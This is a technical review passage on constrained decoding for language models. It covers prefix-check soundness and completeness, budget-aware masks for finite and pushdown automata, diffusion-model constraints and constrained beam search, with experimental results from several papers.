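*SEM-CTRL*, by Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, expresses rules as answer set grammars, which add logical conditions and background knowledge to a grammar. It applies them to tasks that include planning.

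### Two ways for a prefix check to be wrong

A prefix check is sound if it never accepts a dead end, meaning a prefix with no valid completion, and complete if it never rejects a prefix that has a valid completion. An exact check is both sound and complete. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, use these definitions in a general algorithm for constrained decoding:

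1. Put the empty prefix on a list.
2. Take an entry from the list. The decoding strategy determines which one.
3. If the entry ends with the end token, run the final test. Return the text if it passes and discard it if it fails.
4. Otherwise run the prefix check. If it rejects the entry, discard it. If it accepts, add every one-token extension to the list. Then go back to step 2.

They prove in their soundness lemma that validity depends only on a correct final test, so an unsound prefix check wastes time on dead ends but never leads to invalid output.

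Their completeness result covers top-k sampling, which draws from the k most likely next tokens, and top-p (nucleus) sampling. If the prefix check is complete, any valid text that the sampler could produce without the check remains possible with it, at least as often. The proof is that when a run ends in a valid text, every prefix in that run had a valid completion, so a complete check accepts them all and the same run can still happen.

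On the snow tree, where every text has two words, an exact check rejects "summer sun" and "winter wind". As the lemma requires, the probabilities of "summer snow" and "winter snow" both rise, the first from 0.03 to 0.6 and the second from 0.28 to 0.4. The mask therefore makes "summer snow" more likely than "winter snow", although it was less likely before.

The lemma's guarantee covers only texts that the sampler could already find. With a nucleus threshold of 0.5, the sampler keeps only "summer" and then only "sun", so it could never have produced a valid text and the guarantee does not apply.

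Greedy decoding has the same limit. It is top-k sampling with k = 1, so the lemma applies. If the plain greedy text is valid, the constrained decoder returns it too. But greedy decoding follows a single path, so it cannot reach every valid text. With an exact check on the snow tree, it always returns "summer snow", even though "winter snow" is much more likely.

For beam search even the relative guarantee fails, because discarding one prefix makes room for another. Suppose the rule forbids "bad", the beam holds two prefixes, and the first word is "bad" (0.5), "mild" (0.3) or "cold" (0.2). Without a check, the beam keeps "bad" and "mild". If "bad" has fifty equally likely continuations, each has probability 0.01, so "mild spring", which is valid, ranks first at 0.12. With the check, "cold" takes the place of "bad", and "cold winter" at 0.18 ranks above "mild spring". The check improves the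 result here, but if a check is complete but not sound, the free place could go to an undetected dead end whose continuations push out the valid text.

### Testing equivalence and type safety

ChopChop treats a prefix as the set of all programs that begin with it. This set is usually infinite, so ChopChop builds a finite description of it, removes the programs that break the rule, and tests whether any remain. Suppose the rule requires a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the prefix is `1+2`. The check rejects a second `+`, because that would leave 2 as a finished even number. It accepts another `2`, because the model could still reach `1+221`.

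Nagy and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a model had to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one. The check accepted programs that a fixed set of rewrite rules, such as x + y → y + x, could derive from the original. In the second, the model had to write TypeScript that compiled. The table gives their total results across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each run at five sampling temperatures.

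| Task | Runs | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program, plain prompt | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Equivalent program, prompt asking for marked-off code | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

Constraining output with a grammar alone did little to improve equivalence. One model wrote an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version", and the permissive grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. On TypeScript, using a grammar alone did worse than using no constraint, probably because the grammar covered only a small part of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. The tool by Mündler and colleagues supports more of TypeScript and succeeded in 1,035 of the 1,080 runs.

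In ChopChop's unsuccessful runs, the decoder typically ran out of time or tokens before it produced a valid program. Sometimes the model had made a mistake that caused trouble only later, such as declaring a variable constant and then needing to change it. The check accepted the declaration because it was legal. When the check later blocked the change, the model often wrote blank lines or comments instead.

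The check added about 50 to 560 milliseconds per token, depending on the model and task. Without it, the largest model took 81 milliseconds to produce a token. These models are old and fairly weak, so the gains are better evidence about the method than about how often a current model needs it.

### A prefix check as a heuristic

A prefix check can serve as the heuristic h in A*. The value of h is 0 when the check accepts a prefix and infinity when it rejects one.

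This heuristic is admissible if the check is complete. An accepted prefix gets h = 0, which cannot exceed the true remaining cost. A rejected prefix gets h = ∞, but a complete check rejects a prefix only when it has no valid completion, so the true remaining cost is also infinite. A* with a complete check therefore keeps its likelihood guarantee. An incomplete check can break that guarantee by giving an infinite estimate to a prefix that has a valid completion.

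Because h has only two possible values, it is inconsistent only when the check rejects a prefix x but accepts its extension y, and the step between them has a finite cost. An exact check never does this, because any valid completion of y is also a valid completion of x. A check that is complete but unsound may correctly reject a dead end and then wrongly accept its extension one token later. This does no harm in a tree search, because the search has already discarded x and never reaches y.

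An exact check also makes backtracking unnecessary when length is unlimited. Suppose the current prefix has a valid completion. If the prefix is itself valid, the decoder can end the text. Otherwise, the check accepts at least the next token of that completion. Any token the check accepts produces a new prefix that also has a valid completion. By induction, the decoder never gets stuck, provided that a valid text exists and can be written with tokens in the vocabulary.

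But a decoder that never gets stuck may still never finish. With an exact check for "snow", a greedy decoder could keep describing the sun and never write the word. ChopChop's equivalence check is exact for its rewrite rules, yet 32 of the 150 runs with the plain prompt failed. Under a token budget, a check must also account for the tokens that remain.

The heuristic is also a weak guide because it only identifies dead ends. Among the remaining prefixes it is no better than h = 0, so it doesn't favour "winter" over "summer" on the snow tree.

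Some rules cannot be checked exactly. For their type-safety problem, Nagy and colleagues cite a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every set of possible programs, whether the set contains a well-typed one. A designer working with such a rule has to give up one of the two properties.

ChopChop gives up soundness by using a type check that keeps every well-typed program and some ill-typed ones. The heuristic stays admissible, but the decoder can enter dead ends and needs both backtracking and a final test. Mündler and colleagues designed a sound check, which accepts a prefix only when it finds a valid completion. This avoids dead ends, but where no exact check exists, a sound one must reject some usable prefixes. The search can then miss the most probable valid program or, in the worst case, find no valid program at all.

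### Words that cross token boundaries

Automata for written rules read characters, but a model emits tokens. Blocking the token "bad" doesn't block the word, because the model can also write it as "b" + "ad" or "ba" + "d". So the check has to run on the decoded string.

The "bad" automaton does this by reading a token's characters in order. If the text ends in "b", the token "ad" takes the automaton through "ends in ba" to "dead", so the check rejects it. The same token is harmless from the start state. A fixed list of blocked tokens would either omit "ad" and let "bad" through, or include it and block harmless uses.

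Rules about single letters are easier to test because no token boundary can split an "e". In an early experiment from 2022, GPT-2-medium had an error rate of 28.2% under a ban on that letter. Fine-tuning on books written without it, such as the novel *Gadsby*, lowered the rate to 0.5% after 5 passes through the data and 0.3% after 20. Removing every token with an "e" lowered it to zero, even without fine-tuning. The filter also necessarily improved the model's predictions of e-free text, because removing forbidden tokens and rescaling can only raise the probabilities of the others. Token filters worked less well for rules about whole words, such as rhyme or syllable counts, because they relied on the model writing each word in one step.

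Koo and colleagues offer a general solution, which treats the conversion of tokens back into text as a machine that reads tokens and outputs characters. Combining this machine with a character automaton produces a new automaton that reads tokens directly and accepts every token sequence that spells a valid text. A program can build the new automaton in advance, so each step of generation needs only a table lookup. Some valid texts may still be impossible to generate with the available vocabulary, for example if the rule requires a hexadecimal number but the tokens contain only the digits 0 to 9.

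Programming languages add a complication because their parsers read units such as `true` or `]` instead of single characters. One token may contain part of a unit (`tru`), a whole one, or several (`}]`). Fast implementations precompute how tokens and units interact, and errors arise in this step. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests of published decoders found some that blocked usable tokens, some that produced invalid text, and some that never finished preprocessing.

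Bhat and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that one such algorithm, GreatGramma, is exact, and in the process found a bug in its published design. That design allowed the end token in the automaton's start state so that empty text could end immediately. Suppose a unit must match the pattern (ab)*a, which allows "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. After "ab", the automaton is back in its start state, so the published design also accepted "ab", which is not a complete unit. The corrected version uses a separate start state.

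The proof requires that every character also be a token and that the language have a separator, such as a space or new line, that can go between any two units without changing the meaning. The paper's simplified version of JSON has such a separator, but Python and YAML may not, because indentation matters in both. A proven prefix check depends on these conditions holding for the grammar in use, which is a good reason to keep the final test.

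### Text with gaps

Diffusion language models start with a fixed number of empty positions, predict a probability distribution for every position at once, fill in a few, and repeat. Because they don't fill the positions from left to right, the text at an intermediate step can have gaps, and a left-to-right check cannot get past the first one.

Checking each position separately doesn't work either. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop can go in either position, but a model that fills the positions independently can produce "..". Their method applies to rules that a finite automaton can express. It works backwards through the positions and calculates, for each state, the total probability of all valid ways to fill the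 rest. It then samples whole texts in proportion to their probability at that step, so every sample is valid and has the right length. On a function-calling test, the accuracy of the model Dream-7B rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling.

Nested formats of unlimited depth need a different method. The first such method, in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025), checks whether the gaps can be filled to produce a valid text. To keep the calculation manageable, it lets each gap hold any number of tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, show why that makes the check unsound. Suppose a C program contains `for (`, then one empty position, and the model proposes `)` for the next position. A `for` statement needs two semicolons between the brackets, which usually take two tokens. The older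 check still accepts the bracket, and the program can no longer be completed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues fill the gaps with actual guesses instead:

1. The model proposes a token for an empty position.
2. The decoder takes the text up to the rightmost filled position and samples 10 ways to fill its gaps, using the probabilities that the model has already computed.
3. An ordinary parser tests whether each of the 10 filled texts can continue to a valid one.
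4. If at least one can, the decoder accepts the proposed token. Otherwise it rejects the token and the model proposes another.

After five rejections in a row, the decoder copies in the last filling that passed. If that leaves the text unchanged, the decoder also adds one token that the parser allows.

Apart from the length limit, this check is sound, because each accepted token comes with a filling that works. It isn't complete, since 10 guesses can all fail when an eleventh would have succeeded. To measure how often this happens, Zhang, Li and colleagues took the beginnings of correct C++ programs and hid about a fifth of the tokens. At least one of the 10 guesses worked in 98.1% of cases for Dream-7B and 97.3% for LLaDA-8B. The check would therefore have wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of these texts, so a heuristic built from it would not be admissible. Dang and Ermon object that such sampling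 cannot guarantee a valid text within any fixed number of attempts.

The results are still strong. The table shows how often a single output from Dream-7B had valid syntax. The third column gives the results when the model had to write from left to right so that an ordinary prefix check would work. SMILES is a notation for molecules.

| Format | No constraint | Left to right | Gaps of any length | Lookahead-then-verify |
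|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 86.8% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| C++ | 76.2% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Java | 69.5% | 84.8% | not tested | 90.9% |
| Go | 64.6% | 78.4% | not tested | 89.3% |
| SMILES | 74.0% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues traced the remaining Java failures mainly to the 256-token limit. Java programs tend to be long, and some reached the limit before closing their last brackets. The parser in step 3 tests whether unfinished text can be completed validly, but not whether the completion will fit within the limit.

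## Leaving room for a valid ending

An exact prefix check accepts a prefix if any valid completion exists, however long, but a decoder with a token budget needs a completion that fits in its remaining tokens. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model writing JSON can keep opening braces, and an exact check accepts each one because closing braces could still follow. If the budget runs out before the model closes them all, the output is invalid.

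Users of language models run into this problem. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025), a help page from a company that runs models for customers, lists token limits first among the things to check when JSON breaks off partway. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, set tight token limits for JSON tasks and found that models mostly wasted tokens on spaces and line breaks, which make JSON easier to read. Asking for compact output hardly helped. Without any constraint, it raised the share of valid outputs from 1% to 8% for Gemma2-2B and left it at 2% for Llama2-7B.

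To prevent this, a decoder needs the distance to acceptance, which is the smallest number of further tokens that would turn the prefix into a valid finished text. It can then block any token after which this distance would exceed the number of tokens left. Both numbers include the end token.

### An exact budget check for finite automata

When a finite automaton can express the rule, the decoder can apply this test exactly. Dang and colleagues call their method globally constrained decoding. Before generation starts, it works backwards from the end of the budget:

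1. For zero tokens left, mark the accepting states.
2. For one token left, mark every state from which some token leads to a state marked in step 1.
3. Repeat for two tokens left, then three, and so on up to the full budget.

During generation, the decoder tracks the automaton's current state and looks up the state each possible next token would lead to. It allows a token only if that new state is marked for the number of tokens that would remain.

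In the notation of the paper, the budget is n tokens. The backward message β_t(s) is 1 if state s can reach an accepting state in exactly n − t more tokens, and 0 otherwise. The forward message α_t(s, v) is 1 if writing token v at position t would lead to state s. The decoder allows v at position t if at least one state s has

α_t(s, v) = 1 and β_t(s) = 1

Because β counts an exact number of tokens, a text that ends early has to fill the rest of the budget with padding.

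Take the rule "must contain snow", with each word as one token and a budget of four tokens. The automaton now needs a third state, "ended", for texts that finished after "snow" appeared. An end token before "snow" leads to a dead state.

| Tokens left | "Not seen yet" | "Seen" | "Ended" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no mark | no mark | marked |
| 1 | no mark | marked | marked |
| 2 or more | marked | marked | marked |

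If the model begins with "summer sun", it has two tokens left. Any third word except "snow" would leave the automaton in "not seen yet" with one token left, and that state has no mark. The decoder therefore allows only "snow", and after it only the end token. The result, "summer sun snow", passes the test but makes little sense as a sentence.

The marks depend only on the automaton and the budget, so the decoder can calculate them once and use them for the whole generation. If the start state has no mark for the full budget, no valid text fits, and the decoder can report this before it writes anything.

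Dang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 128 tokens. Every output it produced had the required JSON form. With an ordinary mask, which ignores the budget, 95.3% of outputs did when four candidate texts were kept at once and 95.4% when sixteen were, so extra candidates barely helped. The budget check took 1.86 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.83 for the ordinary mask and 1.69 for no constraint. A slower, probabilistic version also considers how likely the valid completions are.

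The size of the automaton is a bigger obstacle than the time per token. Suppose a function accepts values x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, and a call must include at least one matching pair. A deterministic automaton must record which x values have appeared, so its size grows exponentially with n. Globally constrained decoding also works with nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states. Such an automaton can have a separate path for each pair, so its size grows in proportion to n. For the SQL grammar that Dang and colleagues used, the nondeterministic automaton over tokens had about 32,000 states, while the program building a deterministic one ran out of memory.

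When a deterministic automaton is small enough, one number per state, its distance to acceptance, can replace the table of marks. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, computes these distances with a shortest-path algorithm. The decoder allows a token if 1 plus the distance from the state it leads to is no more than the number of tokens left. Asadulaev's program also inserts text that the rule forces, such as the next key in a JSON object, without running the model, and subtracts those tokens from the number left.

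Asadulaev proves that this is the least restrictive mask that guarantees a valid output. If a token passes the test, the shortest path from the new state gives an ending that fits, so the decoder can always finish. If a token fails, no ending fits. A mask that allowed such a token could not guarantee a valid output, because if a model gave that token a much higher probability than the others, the decoder would write it and then run out of room. On the schemas in Asadulaev's tests, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens of the budget.

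### Overestimates and underestimates

A pushdown automaton has infinitely many possible stacks, so a program can't list the distance to a valid ending for each one. Decoders for nested formats usually estimate this distance, and what they can guarantee depends on whether they estimate too high or too low.

If each token counts as one step, the distance to acceptance is the length of the shortest valid completion. An estimate of this distance is admissible if it never exceeds the true distance. A budget check that uses an admissible estimate never rejects a prefix that can still be completed within the budget, because the estimate is at most the true distance. But if the estimate is too low, the check can accept a prefix that can't be completed within the budget. In the terms used for prefix checks, it is complete but may be unsound.

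With an overestimate, by contrast, every prefix that the check accepts can be completed in time, because the true distance fits whenever the overestimate does. The check is therefore sound, but it may be incomplete because it may reject other prefixes that could also be completed in time.

Suppose square brackets must balance. The prefix is `[[[`, and the vocabulary contains `[`, `]`, `]]` and the end token. If the model opens a fourth bracket, the shortest ending is `]]`, `]]` and the end token, so the true distance is 3. Assuming one closing bracket per token gives an estimate of 5, and assuming a `]]]]` token, which the vocabulary lacks, gives 2.

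| Tokens left before the fourth `[` | Tokens left after it | True distance: 3 | One bracket per token: 5 | Imaginary `]]]]` token: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | fits | rejects | accepts |
| 3 | 2 | does not fit | rejects | accepts |

With four tokens left, there is room for the fourth bracket, but the overestimate forbids it. The model can still close its three open brackets, so the output will be valid, though it may be less deeply nested than it would have been otherwise. With three tokens left, the underestimate allows the fourth bracket even though it leads to a dead end.

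An underestimate suits A* and other searches that can back out of a dead end. A greedy decoder can't take back a token, so an overestimate is safer.

Even an estimator that always overestimates can leave the decoder stuck. Suppose three tokens are left and the estimate for the current prefix is 3. If the estimate for every possible extension is 5, the check rejects them all, even though a completion exists. To prevent this, the estimate must always fall by at least one for some next token. This requirement is nearly the reverse of consistency, which limits how fast an estimate may fall.

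An estimate has this property if it is the length of an actual completion available to the decoder. After the decoder writes the first token of that completion, the remaining tokens form a completion one token shorter. The decoder can always follow this completion but isn't required to.

### Nested formats in SWYB

Collura and colleagues built a decoder called SWYB on this principle for context-free grammars, the class that pushdown automata can check. An earlier decoder from the same group, ABS, had used distances to acceptance for finite automata. SWYB makes the larger problem finite by setting a maximum stack height, H, and prepares its estimates in three steps:

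1. Translate the grammar into a pushdown automaton.
2. Give each unit of the grammar, such as a bracket or a keyword, a weight equal to the fewest tokens that can spell it. If a unit can take many forms, as a number can, use a shortest form.
3. Work backwards from the accepting states, adding up weights, to find the lowest total for each combination of state and stack up to height H.

These totals can be too high because one token may cover several units. For example, `]` and `}` count as two tokens even if the vocabulary contains `]}`. If generation reaches a combination that is missing from the table, SWYB tries to compute its distance on the spot and stores the result.

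At each step, SWYB considers the model's most likely tokens, along with legal continuations that the automaton supplies. It runs each candidate through the automaton and drops any whose estimated distance to a valid ending exceeds the number of tokens that would remain. It then raises the scores of some of the remaining candidates towards the best score, most strongly when the estimated distance is close to the number of tokens left. Finally, it keeps the M best prefixes, as in beam search.

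Collura and colleagues prove by induction that SWYB returns a valid text whenever the estimated distance at the start is within the budget T. They show that after k steps, the beam always contains either a finished valid text or a prefix whose estimated distance is at most T − k.

The claim is true at the start by assumption. If it is true after some step and the beam holds a finished text, SWYB copies that text forward. If the beam holds no finished text, the estimate for the unfinished prefix comes from an actual completion. The automaton always proposes the first token of that completion, even if the model gives it a very low probability, and adding it produces a prefix whose estimate still fits the budget. So at least one suitable candidate exists. Every other unfinished candidate has passed the same budget check, so it doesn't matter which M candidates SWYB keeps. After T steps no tokens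 remain, so the claim can only be true if the beam contains a finished text.

The proof holds even with M = 1, but SWYB is still not "search-complete" because it limits how many automaton paths it follows for each token and how many prefixes it keeps.

If the starting estimate exceeds the budget, SWYB reports that it can't certify a completion. A completion that fits the budget may still exist, because the estimate can be too high. Collura and colleagues write at one point that an estimate above the remaining budget rules out any completion within the stack limit, but this is true only when the estimate is exact, as they make clear in their discussion of limitations.

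The experiments tested SWYB with a budget of 120 tokens on 100 JSON tasks, 1,034 database questions to answer in SQL, and 6,185 drone instructions to translate into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for conditions on the order of events. They compared SWYB with five other constrained decoders on JSON, two on SQL and one on LTL. The table gives the range across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

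| Measure | No constraint | Other constrained decoders | SWYB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 56.4–93.6% | 88.0–96.0% | 100% |
| JSON that fits its schema | 49.4–87.4% | 77.0–90.0% | 100% |
| Seconds per JSON output | 0.96–1.74 | 0.96–7.36 | 3.46–4.05 |
| Valid SQL | 92.9–99.2% | 86.1–99.9% | 100% |
| SQL that returns the right answer | 46.3–61.4% | 39.6–59.2% | 51.5–62.8% |
| Seconds per SQL output | 0.53–0.88 | 2.01–10.74 | 6.25–13.03 |
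| Valid LTL | 94.6–98.8% | 99.9–100% | 100% |
| LTL with the right meaning | 9.6–30.9% | 15.2–31.0% | 22.1–31.6% |
| Seconds per LTL output | 0.17–0.29 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.78–1.69 |

The advantage in validity is largest for JSON. For SQL, drawing ten outputs and discarding the invalid ones gave 99.1% to 100% valid queries in about the same time as SWYB, but fewer correct answers (47.8% to 61.5%).

Preparation time varies widely between grammars. It averaged 0.29 seconds for a JSON schema and took 0.42 seconds for LTL with up to 50 nested brackets. For SQL it took 3 hours and 40 minutes, with a stack limit that allowed only three nested queries. SWYB can reuse the results for any task with the same grammar, so SQL's long preparation time is acceptable for a fixed query language but not for a grammar that changes with each request.

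### Whether a larger budget would help

Raising the token limit prevented many of the original failures, but not all of them. Collura and colleagues reran four of the rival decoders on the JSON tasks with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. At 512 tokens, 95% to 100% of the outputs were valid JSON, compared with 88% to 96% at 120 tokens. Larger budgets brought no further improvement.

The share that fitted the schema also stopped improving, at 79% to 93%. Collura and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a distance estimate, arguing that the decoders keep opening new structures instead of closing them. That can't explain every case, because on two of the models SynCode produced valid JSON every time, and so closed all its brackets, yet only 83% and 92% of the outputs fitted their schemas. A decoder that enforced the whole schema couldn't finish a text that broke it. More likely,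 SynCode was enforcing only general JSON syntax, whereas SWYB used a separate grammar for each schema. Part of SWYB's lead on schemas therefore probably comes from enforcing a stricter rule, not from its distance estimates.

A larger token budget can also slow generation. With Llama-3.1-8B, SynCode's average time per output rose from 13 seconds at 512 tokens to 114 seconds at 4,096, with no change in validity. The time roughly doubled whenever the budget did, which suggests that some outputs continued until they reached the limit.

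### Simpler estimates for JSON

TruncProof, the decoder by Kato and Tarashima, covers fewer grammars than SWYB but needs only about five seconds of preparation. It works with LL(1) grammars, including one for JSON. A parser for such a grammar reads text from left to right, looking one unit ahead and never revising a decision. The parser keeps a stack of the parts still to be matched, so estimating the distance to a valid ending is mostly addition.

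After `{"days": [1`, for example, the parser still expects `]` and `}`. TruncProof estimates how many tokens are needed to finish by adding the minimum for completing the current unit to the minimum for each expected unit. As in SWYB, the estimate is too high if one token could write both brackets. Each estimate is the length of an actual token sequence, so the decoder can always finish if the budget was large enough at the start. With greedy decoding on Gemma2-2B, the check added 3.9 milliseconds per token to the model's 21.8.

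Asadulaev uses an even simpler estimate for recursive schemas, such as a tree whose nodes contain further nodes. The estimate is the number of bytes in the shortest completion, assuming that each byte takes a whole token. For square brackets, this is the "one bracket per token" estimate. It is safe because every byte is a token in the model's vocabulary, so the decoder can always write the completion one byte at a time. Asadulaev proves this and notes that the estimate can be more restrictive than necessary, unlike the exact mask for finite automata.

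### Keeping one completion in reserve

Some rules don't fit any context-free grammar. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, had a model translate sentences into discourse representation structures, a formal notation for meaning. The notation allows references to later concepts. For instance, `Patient +1` means that the action affects the next concept in the output, so the output can't end until that concept appears. The references must also form a connected graph without cycles.

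The distance to acceptance now depends on the whole graph so far. Zhang uses a small program to build a completion for the current text instead of computing that distance, and the rule's checker replays the completion to verify it. After `person.n.01 help.v.01 Agent -1 Patient +1`, the program can add `entity.n.00`, a generic concept that gives `Patient +1` a target. If `entity.n.00` and the end token fit within the budget, the text has a verified completion.

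Zhang's method, accepting-path decoding, always keeps one such completion in reserve. Before each token it does the following:

1. Take the tokens that the model ranks above the first token of the stored completion, starting with the most likely.
2. For each one, try to build and verify a completion that would fit the remaining budget.
3. At the first success, write that token and store the new completion in place of the old one.
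4. If there is no success, write the first token of the stored completion and keep the rest.

The stored completion always fits in the remaining token budget. Each step reduces the budget by one, and the decoder either uses one token of the completion or replaces the whole completion with another that fits. When the budget reaches zero, the stored completion must be empty, so the text is finished and valid. The proof requires a verified completion at the start but assumes nothing else about the program that builds completions. If that program fails, the decoder has to give up a token that the model ranked higher, but it can still finish the text.

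Zhang compared accepting-path decoding with a decoder that builds completions the same way but never stores one. With a limit of 68 tokens, the second decoder got stuck on one of 1,132 test sentences. Zhang then blocked some of the new completions to imitate a less capable program. The second decoder finished 799 sentences when 25% were blocked and 344 when 75% were blocked. Accepting-path decoding finished all 1,132 each time.

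Two simpler methods also work fairly well. One generates with an ordinary mask and, if the text doesn't fit, goes back to the last point from which a verified completion would fit. It was about as accurate as accepting-path decoding, but it had to delete up to 27 tokens from an output, which is a problem if another program has already started to read the text.

The other method stops the model a fixed number of tokens before the limit and uses the remaining tokens to complete the output. With a limit of 68 tokens and 16 of them reserved, it put placeholders into 162 of the 1,132 outputs, compared with two for accepting-path decoding. It did much better on abstract meaning representation, another notation for the meaning of sentences, where completing an output mostly means closing brackets. With eight tokens reserved, it made every output valid and was almost as accurate as accepting-path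 decoding.

### The quality of texts that fit

The table compares the tests of the three other decoders, but their length limits differ too much to rank the methods by these results. Kato and Tarashima allowed 1.1 times the length of each reference answer, Asadulaev tried a range of limits down to the smallest that could hold a valid text, and Zhang's limit was long enough for nine out of ten reference outputs.

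| Decoder | Test | Valid without a budget check | Valid with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruncProof | 100 JSON tasks | 1–36% | 100% |
| Least restrictive mask | 90 JSON outputs | 3 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Byte estimate | 61 outputs with recursive schemas | 2 of 61 | 54 of 61 |
| Accepting-path decoding | 1,132 sentences | 93.5% | 100% |

The seven failures with recursive schemas don't necessarily contradict Asadulaev's proof, which applies only if the byte estimate fits the budget at the start. Some of the budgets were probably large enough for a valid text but too small for that estimate.

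A valid text that fits can still be a poor answer. Asadulaev asked a model to extract the details of an event, including a list of attendees, with three different token budgets, and all three outputs passed the test. With 320 tokens, the output listed three people. With 48, it listed one, whose name was just "Dr.". With 32, the list, the venue and the city were all empty.

Kato and Tarashima measured this loss by counting outputs that matched the reference answer exactly. With greedy decoding on Gemma2-2B, the existing constrained decoder Outlines produced valid JSON for 36% of tasks and the right answer for 22%. TruncProof raised validity to 100%, but only 21% of its answers were right. The model had often used too many tokens early on, so the budget check forced it to finish with whatever fitted. Combining TruncProof with beam search of width ten raised the share of right answers to 37%.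 A tree search that tried complete continuations before choosing each token raised it to 58%, but took 20 times as long as greedy decoding.

Zhang's results follow the same pattern. Accepting-path decoding normally scored 91.3 out of 100 for agreement with the reference graphs. When Zhang blocked 75% of new completions, every output was still valid, but the score fell to 37.2 because the decoder relied heavily on its generic reserve.

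In SWYB, too, the guarantee of validity and the quality of the output come from different parts of the decoder. With Llama-3.1-8B and only one prefix in the beam, all of SWYB's SQL queries were valid, but only about 22% returned the right answer, compared with 53.8% for the same model without constraints. Collura and colleagues explain that when the model's choice breaks the grammar, a decoder with a single prefix often has to take a token that the automaton proposed. With four prefixes, about 61% of the queries returned the right answer.

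## Keeping valid candidates in a beam search

SWYB's SQL queries were valid with one prefix in the beam and mostly correct with four. The wider beam could improve the output only because a distance check had already removed every prefix that couldn't finish in time. An ordinary beam has no such check, so widening it may only add more invalid texts.

### How a beam loses every valid text

With a beam of one and no prefix check, beam search is the same as the greedy decoding that failed on the snow tree. At the first step it discards "winter", which also removes "winter snow", and at the second step it discards "summer snow". The only text left for the final test is invalid.

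An exact prefix check rarely helps with a required word, because it accepts every prefix and leaves the ranking as it was.

Anderson and colleagues considered and rejected two simple ways to make beam search follow a rule. The first is to test the finished texts, which works only if a valid one is still in the beam. When valid texts are improbable, that may require an infeasibly large beam. The second is to require every partial text to meet the rule, which fails because a caption cannot contain all its required words from the first step.

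The bound on A*'s search also applies to beam search, so a beam that holds 1/p candidates never discards a text with probability p. A beam that size is practical for a short phrase like "winter snow" but not for a whole paragraph, which has a much lower probability.

### One beam for each automaton state

Constrained beam search, the method that Anderson and colleagues proposed instead, gives each state of the rule's automaton its own beam.

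1. Put the empty text in the beam of the start state.
2. Extend every text in every beam by every possible word.
3. Run the automaton on each extended text and move the text to the beam of the state it reaches.
4. Keep the b most probable texts in each beam.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until an accepting state's beam holds a finished text that is more probable than every unfinished one.

A text that contains "snow" now competes only with other texts that contain it. With b = 1 on the snow tree, "summer" still displaces "winter" at the first step, because neither contains the word. At the second step, "summer sun" and "summer snow" go to different beams, so the search keeps both. It returns "summer snow", which is valid but has a probability of only 0.03. With b = 2, it returns "winter snow".

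Every text the search returns is valid because it comes from an accepting state. Even with b = 1, the search finds a valid text whenever one fits the token budget, provided that the model gives every token some probability and that finished texts have a state of their own. Suppose some text of t tokens leads to a given state. Its first t − 1 tokens lead to an earlier state, and by induction the beam for that earlier state holds at least one text. Adding the same last token to that text also leads to the given state, so the beam there cannot be empty.

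The argument fails if some probabilities are zero. If "snow" could never follow "summer", a search with b = 1 would keep "summer" and end with nothing to return, even though "winter snow" exists. If no valid text fits the budget, no finished text reaches the accepting beams, and the search must report failure.

Anderson and colleagues tested the method on image captions. They removed every training caption that mentioned any of eight objects, such as zebras and pizza, and then required each new caption to include words predicted by a separate image tagger. With four required words, the F1 score for these objects, which combines missed and mistaken mentions, rose from 0 to 54.0 out of 100, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier system.

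Some captions met the rule without making sense. One image had the tags "bed", "couch", "woman" and "girl", and its caption was "A woman and a girl couch on a bed". In a second test, the search had to include the correct name of the main object. Human evaluators rated 22% of those captions as good as or better than a person's, compared with 11% without the required name.

The main drawback is the cost, since the number of beams doubles with each required word.

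### Counting the words instead of listing them

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, avoided this doubling by keeping one beam for each number of required tokens a prefix can contain, regardless of which tokens they are. Four single-token words need five beams, for counts of zero to four, whereas constrained beam search needs 16.

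At each step, a row can receive new prefixes in three ways:

- A prefix already in the row adds one of the model's most likely tokens.
- A prefix in the row below adds the first token of a required phrase that it hasn't used.
- A prefix in the row below that is partway through a required phrase adds the next token of that phrase.

The search then keeps the k best prefixes in the row. A prefix below the top row can always add a required token, so it has an extension one row up. With four required tokens, the top row therefore has at least one prefix after four steps, as long as the model gives those tokens nonzero probability.

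Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, describe the same search in terms of automata. They group prefixes into rows by their distance to an accepting state, which extends the method to any rule that a finite automaton can express.

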